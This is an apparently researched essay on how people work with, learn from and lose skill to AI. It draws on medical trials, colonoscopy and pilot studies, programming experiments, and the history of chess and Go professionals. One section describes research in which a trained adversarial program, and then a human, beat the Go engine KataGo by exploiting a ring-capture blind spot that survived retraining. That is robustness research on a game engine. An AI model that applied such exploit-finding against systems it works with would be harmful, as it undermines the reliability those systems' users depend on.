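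*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) also reports enough data to calculate how an AI would have done alone. Forty-six doctors answered questions about skin disease, then saw the answers and sources given by CORA, an assistant built on the open model Llama 4 Scout. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% over 736 decisions. CORA was right in 473 of the 521 cases that the doctors first got right, and in 171 of the 215 that they first got wrong. Alone, it was therefore right in 644 cases, or 87.5%, which is better than the doctors did with its help.

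The doctors kept their answer in 31 of the 48 cases where they had been right and CORA was wrong, and in 61 of the 171 where they had been wrong and CORA was right. Doctors who had been right kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases when no source seemed to support CORA's mistake, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. These numbers are small. The sources also weren't assigned at random, so harder questions may explain part of the gap. Still, a citation that appears to support a mistake probably makes it harder to catch.

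Experts catch some of the AI's errors. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), the AI advised starting thyroid hormone treatment before a second test had confirmed the diagnosis, and one of nine primary care physicians rejected that advice. The nine made very few harmful changes to their plans after reading the AI's advice. In other trials, advice narrowed the differences between doctors. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) reports that specialists' accuracy varied widely without the AI, but all of them scored between 47% and 50% with it. As in centaur chess, their unaided skill no longer made much difference.

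Written cases may understate what doctors can add, because the doctor sees only the text the AI sees and can't examine the patient. The text also helps the AI because somebody has already picked out the relevant facts. Trials in real clinics avoid both problems. NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) reports better decisions but no significant change in patients' short-term outcomes. That trial compared clinicians with and without the tool, so it can show whether the tool helps clinicians (augmentation), but not whether clinicians with the tool do better than either alone (complementarity).

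Emanuel and colleagues think AI alone will probably soon provide better care than doctors with AI on five cognitive tasks, according to epocrates' summary of their August 2026 article in the medical journal JAMA. Existing trials make this prediction plausible for diagnosis from written information, but provide much less evidence about deciding which information to collect.

### How people learned to beat superhuman Go engines

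Go experts had overlooked a serious flaw in KataGo, a superhuman Go program. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* describes a program trained to defeat KataGo rather than to play Go well. Its creators had it play a fixed copy of KataGo repeatedly and rewarded it for winning. It eventually won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although amateurs could beat it.

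Its main method exploits the rule that a connected group of stones is captured when the opponent fills every empty point next to it. The attacker lets KataGo form a connected ring around a small group of the attacker's stones, then encloses the ring from outside. A decent human player can see that the ring is in danger, but KataGo keeps rating its position as winning until it is too late to save the ring, and the capture decides the game.

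Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, studied these games and learned the method. Without a computer's help, he won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program on a public server. He even won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start. Leela Zero had the same weakness, so comparing the two engines' evaluations would not have exposed it.

Pelrine could understand the error and exploit it in new games, but a program had found it first. Professionals had studied with KataGo for years without making the weakness widely known. They had been looking for good moves, and such rings seldom form when both sides play well, so their study prepared them poorly to find this mistake.

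KataGo's developers later added positions from such attacks to its training, which made the original attack much less effective. In 2024, Tom Tseng and colleagues tested this defence, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different type of neural network. Newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with new versions of the ring. So a defence against every known attack may still leave the underlying weakness in place.

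### Approving a stronger system's decisions

Many plans for using AI in medicine and elsewhere require a person to approve what it decides. Suppose the AI is wrong in a share $e$ of two-answer cases. The approver catches a share $c$ of its errors and mistakenly reverses a share $f$ of its correct decisions. Approval improves the results only if

$$c\,e > f\,(1-e)$$

If the AI is right 90% of the time and the approver catches half its errors, the approver improves overall accuracy only by reversing fewer than 5.6% of its correct decisions. If the AI is right 99% of the time, the limit falls to 0.5%. An approver who was useful last year can therefore do harm this year just because the AI has improved. Approvers also see fewer errors to learn from, and they may lose skill if they seldom make the decisions themselves.

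When an approver rejects the AI's decision, the rejection could lead to another test or a second expert instead of reversing the decision. A mistaken rejection would then delay a correct diagnosis, not overturn it. An approver who is right in only 30% of their objections can then still be worth having, particularly if the errors they catch are serious. This works best when the approver knows something the AI doesn't, such as that the patient never took the drug listed in the record.

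The Go attacks suggest that finding systematic errors should be a job separate from approval. Testers can search for cases that make the system fail, rather than seeing only those that happen to come in, as approvers do. Once testers find a pattern, approvers can learn to recognise it, as Pelrine did.

A hospital could also measure whether the doctors who approve an AI's answers help. It would record each doctor's opinion before the AI's answer appears, keep the AI from seeing that opinion, and later count how many overrides were right. If doctors are right in 70% of their overrides for one type of case and 30% for another, the hospital could let them overrule the AI in the first type and ask for a second examination in the other.

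## How skill is lost when the machine does the work

A doctor who mostly approves an AI's diagnoses makes fewer of her own and may gradually get worse at diagnosis. A trainee in the same hospital may never become good at it. Both may also stop doing some tasks that no longer need a person. All three changes would lower their scores on a test taken without the AI, but the causes differ, and some of the loss isn't worth preventing.

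### Lost, never learned, or no longer needed

Deskilling is the loss of a skill that someone once had. One cause is less practice, since people forget how to do things they stop doing. Another is less attention. A doctor may still look at every image but expect the AI to point out anything important, so she gets little practice at searching.

Failure to acquire a skill mainly affects beginners. They normally learn on easy cases, which are safe to give them and common enough to teach by repetition. Employers often hand these cases to a machine first. A beginner who sees only the hard cases has to start at a level that earlier generations reached after years of work.

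People also abandon skills that no longer matter, such as using a slide rule. In programming, Anthropic expects remembering exact command syntax to matter less than designing the whole system. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, notes that losing a routine skill looks harmless if AI is always available and reliable. But the skill still matters if AI may be unavailable or wrong, or if people need the skill to learn something harder.

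Researchers can detect deskilling only by testing people without the machine, before and after they start using it. Few organisations run such tests. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* argues that the data now collected on AI use show people applying skills they already have, and give little evidence of whether anyone is gaining new ones. The paper doesn't claim that AI is already eroding learning on a large scale.

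### Colonoscopy after AI arrived

In a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a camera through the large bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Some clinics use an AI system that marks suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

In a 2025 study, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced such a system. They looked only at colonoscopies done without the AI, in the three months before the AI was introduced and the three months after. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 procedures before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 after (22.4%), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval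 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for other factors, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower. The review found no other study with direct evidence that clinicians had lost skill after using AI.

The study did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so something else may have changed between the two periods. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, particularly if the clinics tended to use AI for higher-risk patients. A busier schedule could also have left less time for each examination. The confidence interval matches one calculated as if the 1,443 procedures were independent, but only 19 doctors performed them. If a few of those doctors changed a lot, the real uncertainty is larger.

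A Norwegian trial followed doctors for longer. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, had 13 doctors work first without AI, then with it, then without it again, for a total of 5,013 colonoscopies. They counted how often each doctor found a polyp (a growth of any kind) at least 5 millimetres across:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
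|---|---|---|---|
| 7 with up to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while it was on. Neither group did significantly better or worse after losing it than before they had it.

This conflicts with the Polish result less than it seems to. The Polish doctors were still using AI in other procedures when they did the unassisted ones, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may fade once doctors stop using AI. They cite research in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance when the AI was on. If the Polish doctors had got used to looking around less, they could lose that habit fairly quickly.

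The experienced Norwegian doctors also gained nothing from the AI, which may mean that they ignored it and so their skills had little reason to decline. The trial was too small to rule out a moderate loss. The confidence interval for the experienced group includes both a fall to about 23% and a rise to about 31%. The less experienced doctors had roughly 17 months of additional practice between the first phase and the last, which could have hidden a loss caused by the AI.

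The same problem affects a three-year Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI held steady and the best doctors kept improving. Doctors also found invasive cancer more than twice as often in the procedures without AI. A letter about the study, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), suggests that the AI distracts doctors by drawing their attention to tiny growths. Testing doctors without the AI wouldn't reveal this distraction, because it would occur only while the AI is on.

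Even a real loss of skill needn't mean that a clinic finds fewer adenomas overall. Suppose it uses AI in a share $a$ of its procedures, where the AI raises the detection rate by $g$ points, and that skill loss lowers the rate by $l$ points in the rest. The clinic comes out ahead if

$$a\,g > (1-a)\,l$$

Based on earlier trials, Pedersen and colleagues had expected a gain of about 5 points. With that gain and a loss of 6 points, as in Poland, the clinic would have to use AI in more than 55% of its procedures for the gain to outweigh the loss. If experienced doctors gain nothing from the AI, as in Norway, any loss of skill leaves their patients worse off.

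### What airline pilots forgot

Airline pilots have worked with automation for decades. An autopilot moves the controls, and a flight management computer follows a route the pilots enter before departure. In a 1971 experiment, Mengelkoch and colleagues trained pilots and then stopped them from flying for four months. The pilots could still read the instruments and handle the controls, but they had become much worse at remembering procedures and keeping track of their position.

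In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested whether the same happens to pilots who fly constantly but leave much of the work to the computer. They put 16 Boeing 747 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 hours of experience, in a simulator and removed the automation piece by piece.

The pilots had kept most of their handling skills. When they flew by hand towards the airport without automatic guidance, they left their assigned course on one of 48 occasions. They missed their assigned speed seven times, compared with four on autopilot, and their assigned altitude five times, compared with one on autopilot.

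The pilots did worse when they had to navigate with radio beacons instead of the computer. A pilot using beacons must notice each point along the route and reset the equipment there. All but one tuned the beacon correctly, so they hadn't forgotten how it worked. But four failed to set the course for the final approach, three went below the minimum safe altitude, and six took the wrong heading after abandoning the landing. Only one of the 16 made no serious errors.

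The researchers also made instruments fail and secretly switched off the warnings. When the altimeter failed, all 16 pilots said something was wrong, but only 11 compared it with the other altimeters in the cockpit, and 12 strayed from their altitude. When the airspeed readings failed, all but one followed them until an alarm warned that the plane was about to stall. Fourteen then lowered the nose, but only five also increased thrust.

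Attention seems to have played a part. About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. They were thinking about something else 20% of the time when the computer navigated and 5% when they did it themselves. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more also made more navigation errors ($r = 0.56$), though with only 16 pilots, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. We also can't tell from the correlation whether inattention had weakened their skills over the years or just made them careless that day.

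Casner and colleagues didn't test the pilots before the pilots had used automation, so the evidence that they lost skill depends on their earlier training. All 16 said they had once had considerable practice with radio beacons, and none still practised. The experiment also exaggerated the danger, because the copilot had instructions not to point out mistakes.

### Remedies that pilots and doctors have tried

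Regulators limit how long a pilot may go without flying. After almost two years away, a pilot can still fly by sight without passengers, but the limit for flying by instruments is six months. The stricter limit makes sense, since instrument flying relies more on the mental skills that people forget quickly. But these limits only cover time away from flying, so a busy airline pilot easily meets them while the computer does the navigating.

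Many airlines also let pilots turn the automation off for practice. Eleven of the 16 pilots at least sometimes turned off the autopilot, but they left on the flight director, a display that shows which control movements to make. Only two ever turned everything off. Recent practice made no significant difference to how well the pilots flew the arrival and approach. Casner and colleagues think flying with the flight director on probably isn't enough to keep pilots good at reading the instruments.

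Seven pilots said that their airline at least sometimes had them practise with puzzling instrument readings in the simulator, and they handled the failures no better than the rest. The training may have repeated the same few failures, so that pilots learned to recognise those but not to investigate new ones. This is a weak test of the training, because the groups were small and based on what pilots remembered doing.

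Another proposal is to have pilots check each step of the computer's work as it happens. Casner and colleagues doubt whether people can do this reliably, because it is hard to concentrate on a machine that seldom fails. They see more promise in computer-based simulators for practising mental skills.

After the Polish study, experts quoted by The Decoder called for similar measures in medicine, including regular practice without AI. Nobody knows how much practice would be enough, but it needn't lower detection much. The AI raised detection by 7.6 percentage points for the less experienced Norwegian doctors, so turning it off in every tenth procedure would lower their average by about 0.8 points, or fewer than one patient in 100. A clinic could also have a second doctor watch the procedures done without AI.

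### Programmers who never learned the library

Beginners don't yet have the skill to lose, so testing whether AI hinders their learning requires a different kind of experiment. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave programmers something new to learn and randomly chose which of them could use AI while learning it.

In Anthropic's account of the trial, the participants were 52 mostly junior software engineers. All had used the programming language Python at least weekly for over a year, but none knew Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. They had 35 minutes to build two features with Trio. The task imitated a self-guided tutorial, and everyone got a problem, some starter code and a short explanation. The AI group also had an assistant that could see their code and write the correct solution if asked. Everyone knew there would be a quiz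 afterward, and they took it without AI.

The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz, and the other group averaged 67%. The AI users finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant, which used up much of the time the assistant saved them. The gap in scores was largest on questions about finding errors. People without AI had made more errors while working, and fixing them was probably good practice.

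The researchers watched screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they worked:

| How they used the assistant | People | Minutes | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then let it write everything | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it fix or check their code repeatedly | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
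| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |

The twelve people in the last three rows averaged 69%, about the same as those who had no AI, while the twelve in the first three rows averaged 33%. Asking questions therefore seems to preserve learning, even for people who let the assistant write the code. But participants chose how to work, and the groups are tiny. Those who asked better questions may have been more curious or capable programmers who would have scored well anyway. The quiz also came straight after the task, so it didn't measure what people remembered a month later.

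Programmers can also finish a task without understanding what they have made. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 computer science students built a variant of tic-tac-toe as a website. Some had an AI agent that edited their code directly. The others had a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The agent users produced more accurate websites in less time, but did much worse on questions about their own code.

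All the students then had to add new features without the agent, and those who had used it did only slightly better, despite starting from better code. Among students whose first websites were equally accurate, the agent users did worse. That comparison is less reliable than the original one because the agent had affected how accurate the first websites were, so an agent user with an equally accurate website might have been a weaker programmer to begin with. Within the agent group, inexperienced students submitted code as accurate as the experienced students' but understood less of it, so a teacher or employer couldn't have told them apart by looking only at the finished website.

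### Experience and the missing easy cases

People who use AI at work don't always become less able to work without it. Yao describes a call centre where workers who had used an AI assistant still handled customers' messages faster during its outages than they had before it was introduced. They had apparently learned from its suggestions.

How much people learn while using AI may depend on what they already know. David Autor and colleagues gave some of 133 patent lawyers an AI drafting tool for three months. Market Business News' *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience* reports that the tool improved their drafts by 0.34 standard deviations after 10 days and 0.38 after 90. The lawyers then reviewed a patent application without AI. Those with at least seven years' experience did better than similar lawyers who hadn't had the tool. Junior lawyers who had used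 the tool did no better on average than juniors without it, but more of them did either well or badly. Autor and colleagues think the tool sped up learning for some juniors and replaced it for others. Google funded the study, and almost a third of the lawyers didn't finish it.

Another trial found a benefit even for students. National Law Review's *Does AI Make Lawyers Worse at Thinking?* describes how about 100 law students summarised legal materials, some with AI, and then applied them to a client's problem without AI. The researchers had expected the AI users to do worse on the second task, but they did better, probably because they had better summaries to work from. This doesn't mean that they could write such a summary themselves next time.

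Trials in which everyone does the same task can't show what happens when an employer stops giving that task to beginners. Trainee lawyers have traditionally learned by reviewing many documents, and AI now does much of this work. Legal Cheek's *Junior lawyer development at risk as AI takes over volume work* (2026) describes interviews with 16 leaders of large law firms, who worry that juniors will start advanced work before they have the judgement for it. One said that juniors now have less need to consult the original sources. These are the leaders' impressions, and nobody has yet measured whether the juniors' judgement is worse.

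Surgical trainees lost practice earlier, when robots arrived in operating theatres. The robots still needed an expert at the controls, but that expert could do almost the whole operation, so trainees had less to do. Some found their own ways to practise, according to research by Matthew Beane that Yao cites. A hospital or law firm can avoid this problem by keeping some easy cases for beginners, though it has to pay for work that a machine could do faster.

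### Why tournament players kept their skill

Go professionals have studied with superhuman engines for years, and their unaided opening moves got better. Competition rules protect them from most of what happened to the pilots and programmers, because official games still give them regular practice at deciding alone. Players are also less likely to lose attention during these games, because nothing will warn them if they overlook a threat.

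Beginners keep their easy cases too, because they play other beginners. No club gives those games to a stronger engine, since their only purpose is to find out which person plays better. A player whose skill slips will also start losing within months, whereas a doctor whose AI is always on might never find out that their skill has slipped.

Chess shows that players' need to keep a skill depends more on whether the rules allow engines than on the game itself. In formats that allow engines, ordinary chess strength made almost no difference to results, so a correspondence player who forgot how to calculate would have little reason to relearn it. Tournament players still need to calculate because they can't use an engine during play, however good the one they have at home.

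A ban might also work by selecting people who already practise well. Yao followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming contests, where nobody enforces rules against AI. Some also reached international contests that ban AI and are supervised in person. Yao had no record of who used AI, so he looked for signs of it, such as solving more problems at the first attempt and making fewer quick corrections. Among users who never competed in the supervised contests, those with stronger signs of AI use gained about 18 fewer rating points, a shortfall equal to 6% of the average gain. Among users who did compete in them, the difference was smaller and not statistically significant.

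Among people who reached the supervised university contest after AI tools had spread, those with a larger shift towards these signs even tended to have higher team scores, though the evidence is borderline ($p = 0.055$). Yao suggests that the qualifying rounds, which also ban AI, admit people who use it to practise and exclude those who use it instead of practising. But a programmer who simply gets better will also solve more problems at the first attempt, so the higher scores may have nothing to do with AI.

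Universities can copy the tournament rule. Yao cites an MIT committee that suggested letting students use AI freely on assignments in courses that ban it from the main assessment. A student could still have the AI do every assignment, but she would have to take the exam without it.

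## What happens to the expert's profession

Tournament rules help chess players keep their skill, but somebody still has to pay them to play. Chess organisers still pay grandmasters, even though a machine beat the world champion in 1997. But a hospital would have less reason to pay doctors for diagnosing if a cheaper machine could do it equally well.

Patients want the right diagnosis, whether it comes from a person or a machine, but people watching a chess final want to see whether one person can beat another under pressure, which no machine can provide. Human tournaments draw far bigger audiences than online matches between engines, even though the engines play better than any grandmaster and anyone can watch them for free.

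Many professional players earn prizes and appearance fees for competing, and also earn money from lessons, books and commentary, in which they explain which moves are good. Free superhuman engines now identify good moves more reliably, so one would expect them to damage professionals' standing as teachers and judges more than their standing as competitors.

### Chess after Deep Blue

Chess.com, a website for playing and studying chess, had one million members in 2010, 10 million in 2014, 100 million in 2022 and 200 million in 2025, according to its page *Chess Stats*. It passed 250 million in early 2026. All this growth came after chess engines had surpassed the best human players.

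The membership count overstates how many people play, because it includes everyone who ever registered. In 2025 the site had about 225 million members and 15 to 20 million games on a typical day. Even if nobody played twice, at most 40 million members, or 18%, could have played that day, and the real share must be much smaller. The count also doesn't measure how many people watch chess, since most members want to play it themselves, and a stronger machine can't do that for them either.

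People do turn out for famous players, even when a chess engine on a phone could beat either side. *Naroditsky, Carlsen, Divya & Co. Are The 2025 Chess.com Awards Winners* describes a game in which more than 140,000 members together held Magnus Carlsen to a draw.

Chess players have gained new events with prize money, but the world championship match pays less, after inflation, than it did in 2000. Carlsen earned $250,000 for winning the first chess event at the Esports World Cup in 2025, according to *Chess.com Reaches 250 Million Members*, and *Celebrate Another Great Year Of Chess* mentions a new multi-million-dollar tour in the same year. The 2000 world championship match, held three years after Deep Blue's victory, had a prize fund of about $2 million, worth some $3.6 million in 2024 money. The 2024 match had a fund of $2.5 million.

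Engines probably weren't the main reason for the boom. Many people took up chess during the pandemic or after watching *The Queen's Gambit*, a 2020 Netflix series, and Indian participation rose sharply in 2024, when Gukesh Dommaraju became the youngest world champion. Still, the boom shows that people will play and watch a game long after machines have surpassed them at it.

### Lee Sedol's retirement and his later view

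Lee Sedol resigned as a Go professional on 19 November 2019, aged 36. American Go E-Journal's *Lee Sedol retirement reported worldwide* (2019) reports that he won 18 international and 32 domestic titles in a 24-year career. He had quarrelled with the Korean players' association over deductions from his winnings, but he gave AI as his reason for leaving. CNN (2019) quoted him as saying that even if he became the best player again, "there is an entity that cannot be defeated".

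In 2024 Lee Sedol told the New York Times that he could no longer enjoy Go and that people had largely lost their awe for originality, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Lee Sedol*. He wasn't complaining that people had stopped paying to see him. 파이낸셜뉴스's *알파고로 흔들린 바둑인생* (2026) adds that he had assumed he was helping to advance the game's technique. A professional who sees the job this way is trying to find better moves than anyone has found before, which an engine can do without him.

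By March 2026 Lee Se-dol sounded different. *이세돌 “AI 바둑 실력은 신의 경지…한계에 빠진 인간 이끌어”* (김, 2026) reports that on 5 March he described AI's play since 2020 as close to divine. He said he could no longer question its moves, but that it was also taking people past limits they had reached on their own. Four days later he returned to the hotel where AlphaGo had beaten him and used a system of AI agents to build a Go program in about 20 minutes. The Korea Herald's *Lee Se-dol returns to build with AI, not battle it* quotes him as saying, "The human game can continue", because people put personality and emotion into their moves.

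Lee said this at a promotional event organised by the AI company Enhans and sponsored by Anthropic, Nvidia and Microsoft, according to 경향신문's *AI 알파고와 ‘대결’ 이세돌, 이번엔 ‘협업’*. He was also a university professor by then and no longer had to compete.

세계일보's *이세돌 ‘알파고 쇼크’, 이후 10년의 변화…“인간과 AI, 적에서 공진화로”* reports that Lee Sedol still considers an even game against a machine hopeless and has lost with a two-stone handicap. He could barely win when he gave the engine 20 seconds and himself unlimited time. In 2019 he thought being the best human player meant little if a machine was better, but by 2026 he thought games between people were worth playing anyway.

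### Go players and Go money

The growth of chess doesn't mean that every game will keep its players. Government surveys quoted in the Nihon Ki-in's interim reform report (2025), from Japan's main Go association, estimate how many people in Japan play Go and shogi, in millions:

| | 2006 | 2011 | 2016 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 2.05 | 1.53 | 1.40 | 1.05 |
| Shogi | 4.42 | 3.93 | 3.63 | 3.37 |

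Go lost a quarter of its players in the five years after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. It had also lost a quarter between 2006 and 2011, when no program could beat a professional in an even game. Shogi players face superhuman engines too, but their number fell by only 7% after 2016. The last player survey also took place during the pandemic, when it was harder to meet for a game. AI may have made the decline worse, but these figures give little reason to think that it did.

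The Nihon Ki-in's money problems also predate AlphaGo. It has mostly run at a loss for 30 years, and its reform committee blames this partly on payments to professionals. In 1985 it paid 29.1% of its income to 308 active and retired players, and by 2023 it was paying 52.5% to more than 400. It budgeted for a further shortfall of about 79 million yen in the year to March 2026.

Tournaments brought in 1.64 billion of the Nihon Ki-in's 2.74 billion yen of income in 2023. The committee says this income hasn't fallen much, though tournaments have become less profitable. Membership fees fell 4% to 380 million yen in the year to March 2025, according to the association's accounts. The committee wants marketing to focus less on strong players and more on people who find Go interesting but don't play. That would make the association more dependent on spectators, who don't need an engine's advice.

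International prizes had also been losing value for a long time. The Ing Cup, a tournament founded in 1988, paid its first winner $400,000 and still paid the same amount in 2024. Inflation had already halved its value by 2016.

Lee Sedol says that learners in South Korea have to go to a Go club three days a week for at least three years to reach a good level, and he thinks AI could make this easier (곽, 2026, *알파고 10년 만 AI와 바둑 둔 이세돌…“당시 굉장히 위기감…이젠 AI와 협업 관계”*). In his view, many programs play Go well, but almost none teach it. The program he built in March offered a small board for children, and when he hesitated over a move, it suggested a point where his scattered stones could "hold hands".

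A program like this could take pupils away from human teachers. It could also reach children who live too far from a club, and some of them would later want a teacher. A demonstration with a former world champion can't show which effect would be larger, or whether a child would learn much from the program.

### What professionals told Chang Kang-myoung

The novelist and former journalist Chang Kang-myoung interviewed 30 current and former Go professionals and six other Go experts between December 2023 and January 2024. He published the results in June 2025 as a book whose Korean title means "the future that came first". He argues that what happened in Go will happen in many other occupations, including his own.

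Park Byung-kyu, a Go professional who holds the top rank, said AI had seemed frightening, and fellow professional Kim Hyo-jung wondered whether she would have to learn the game all over again, according to 경향신문's *신공지능* (2026). They had spent years learning theory that they now had to discard. According to the book's description on margins.app, being a professional had meant taking pride in belonging to the highest authority on the game.

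Some Go players refused to use AI, others studied with it eagerly, and others gave up Go, according to 오마이뉴스's *눈앞의 현실, AI 시대의 떼어 놓을 수 없는 질문*, a reader's review of the book. The reviewer adds that people in the Go world have practically stopped using words such as *gipung* (a player's personal style) and *gise* (the momentum or fighting spirit behind a move).

Thirty-six interviews can show what the change felt like, but not how many professionals lost income or left because of AI. The interviewees were also looking back almost eight years, and may have remembered the past as better than it was. Still, Chang's main warning, that AI can destroy experts' authority and pride even if they keep their jobs, doesn't depend on those numbers. Lee Sedol is an example of someone who left a job he could have kept.

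Engines may also have changed which professionals succeed. Lee said in July 2026 that the gap between the best players and the rest has widened because the best make better use of AI (서울신문, *‘알파고 대국’ 10주년 맞은 이세돌 “상위 기사들이 AI 활용 잘 해*, 2026). Choi and colleagues' study of professional openings up to 2019 found similar gains at the top and the bottom. Both could be right if weaker professionals can copy openings but learn less from engines about the middle of the game, or if the gap has grown since 2019. A wider gap would concentrate prize money among fewer people, even if sponsors paid as much in total.

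### Who decides whether a move is good

Before engines, Go players who disagreed about a move could often settle it only by reputation. The essay *证道黑白间* (2022) by 萧相风 recounts how the famous Chinese player Nie Weiping once criticised a move by Ma Xiaochun, who replied by asking whether Nie could even understand a world champion's move. The essay notes that an ordinary player with an engine can now comment on world title games for an online audience.

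Professionals were confident in their own judgement during AlphaGo's first game against Lee, and they were wrong. 오마이뉴스's *AI 시대 르포 <먼저 온 미래>와 편집기자 기사가 관통하는 것*, another review of Chang's book, describes how commentators called some of AlphaGo's moves absurd for a professional and concluded that the program wasn't very good. Broadcasts now show the engine's win rate to a decimal place, so viewers would see such a mistake within seconds.

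Viewers can now use an AI's win rate to follow a game that they would once have needed an expert to judge. But when the win rate drops after a move, exploiting the mistake might take fifteen exact moves that neither player will find. A commentator can explain why the position is hard and what each player is probably afraid of, which the win rate doesn't show.

Teachers have lost some authority in the same way, because a pupil can check their advice with an engine at home. Suppose a teacher recommends a simple move with a win rate three percentage points lower than that of the engine's preferred move. The engine's move is better only if the player follows it with several difficult ones, which this pupil would get wrong, so the teacher's move is better for the pupil. Teachers could once give such advice without a reason, but now they have to explain it to a pupil who has seen the numbers.

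In April 2026, Shin Jin-seo said that he had once been a player who looked for fights and had tried to become more like AI. But he said that players shouldn't give up their own style to imitate it, according to 아시아투데이. *신진서의 승전보 다시 읽기* (김택근, 2026) reports that after beating KataGo with a handicap in July, he said he had shown a style that only people have.

The newspaper column that quotes Park and Kim, however, credits Shin's win to his playing like an AI, and his nickname combines his surname with the Korean word for artificial intelligence. The best professionals have also converged most in their corner play, so ignoring the engine in the opening evidently hurts players' results. Shin's advice is easier to follow later in the game, when players have to choose positions they can handle. A recognisable style may also help players attract fans, even when it doesn't help them win.

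### Cheating with engines

Spectators who pay to see a human contest don't get one if a player is secretly following an engine. Online, a player can run the engine on a second device. At a tournament, a cheat might hide a phone or get signals from an accomplice watching the broadcast.

Cheats leave evidence in their moves. A common test counts how many of a player's moves match an engine's first choice, and compares this with what one would expect from an honest player of the same strength:

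$$z = \frac{M - \sum_i p_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)}}$$

$M$ is the number of positions in which the player's move matches the engine's, and $p_i$ is the probability that an honest player would match the engine in position $i$. If the matches are independent, $z$ is the number of standard deviations by which $M$ exceeds the number expected from an honest player.

Suppose a player is expected to match the engine in 55% of 250 positions, or about 138 times, but does so 165 times. The standard deviation is about 7.9, so $z$ is 3.5. An honest player would score that high about once in 4,300 tests, so if a website tested 100,000 honest players, about 23 would score that high by chance. Investigators therefore need either a much higher score or other evidence, such as a player taking the same time over easy and difficult moves.

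The test can also miss a strong player who cheats only at critical moments, where three perfect moves could decide a game. A player who consults an engine for three moves in each of nine games gets help on only 27 of perhaps 270 moves. That adds around 12 matches with the engine's choices and raises $z$ by about 1.5, a level that 7% of honest players reach by chance.

Both statistical and physical evidence pointed to cheating by Igors Rausis, a chess grandmaster whose rating rose by almost 200 points while he was in his fifties. FIDE's investigators already suspected him because of his results. In July 2019 a photograph showed him using a phone in a toilet cubicle during a tournament in Strasbourg, and he admitted cheating. FIDE banned him for six years and took away his grandmaster title.

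A Go case from 2018 shows how hard it is to prove cheating from moves alone. In an online European team league, the organisers found that 98% of an Italian player's moves in the middle of one game were among the top three choices of the engine Leela. They ruled that he had cheated, but an appeals commission overturned the decision. Matching any of three choices is much easier than matching the first. If the player made 50 moves in that part of the game and matched 49 times, his total would be 3.2 standard deviations above the expected number if honest players match 80% of the time, but only 1.9 if they match 90%. A fair verdict would require knowing how often honest players of his strength match in similar positions.

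Policing cheating costs money and reduces trust in the game. Organisers pay for scanners and extra arbiters, and some online events require players to film themselves and their rooms. An honest player who has the best tournament of their life may face an accusation that they can't disprove. Showing the win rate on screen also creates a risk, because an accomplice can read it. Organisers can delay the broadcast, but then viewers at home see every move late.

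## Which findings hold outside games

Chess and Go organisers keep engines out of human games, but most employers want people to use AI. Games also have a goal and a score that nobody disputes, so what happened to Go players may not happen to doctors, programmers or judges.

### From chess and Go to other work

Several researchers who studied games expect their results to apply elsewhere. Cerioli and colleagues, who measured tension on the Go board, suggest that AI can help people handle complexity in professional training and decision-making generally. But they chose a game partly because in natural and economic systems "information is incomplete and outcomes are noisy". Go players can see the whole board, but a company launching a product can't see its rivals' plans, and may never find out whether the product failed because of a bad decision or a recession.

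Krakowski and colleagues apply their results from centaur chess to managers. They expect firms to gain an advantage from a new skill in working with AI. In chess, this skill was unrelated or even negatively related to a player's original ability. Their prediction is plausible for work that resembles calculation. However, a chess engine has the same information as the player, while a manager often knows things about staff and customers that nobody has entered into a system. Her old expertise may therefore keep more of its value.

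Gaessler and Piezunka make the most specific proposals. They think AI could replace scarce training partners for people who must learn how others will respond to them. Airline executives, who sometimes start price wars by accident, could practise against simulated rivals, and a firm could rehearse an auction for mobile bandwidth. In an article for a general audience, they also suggest customer service training, where an AI could play the angry customer for any number of trainees.

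They add that the AI must respond as a real opponent would, which is harder in settings "not as clearly defined and closed as the setting of chess". They also say that an AI that learned from biased data could pass the bias on to trainees, and that trainees who can't work out why the AI responds as it does may learn little from it.

Gaessler and Piezunka also expect training with AI to matter most where people prefer a human expert, the law requires one, or a human is unavoidable, because an AI good enough to train an expert could, in theory, do the expert's job.

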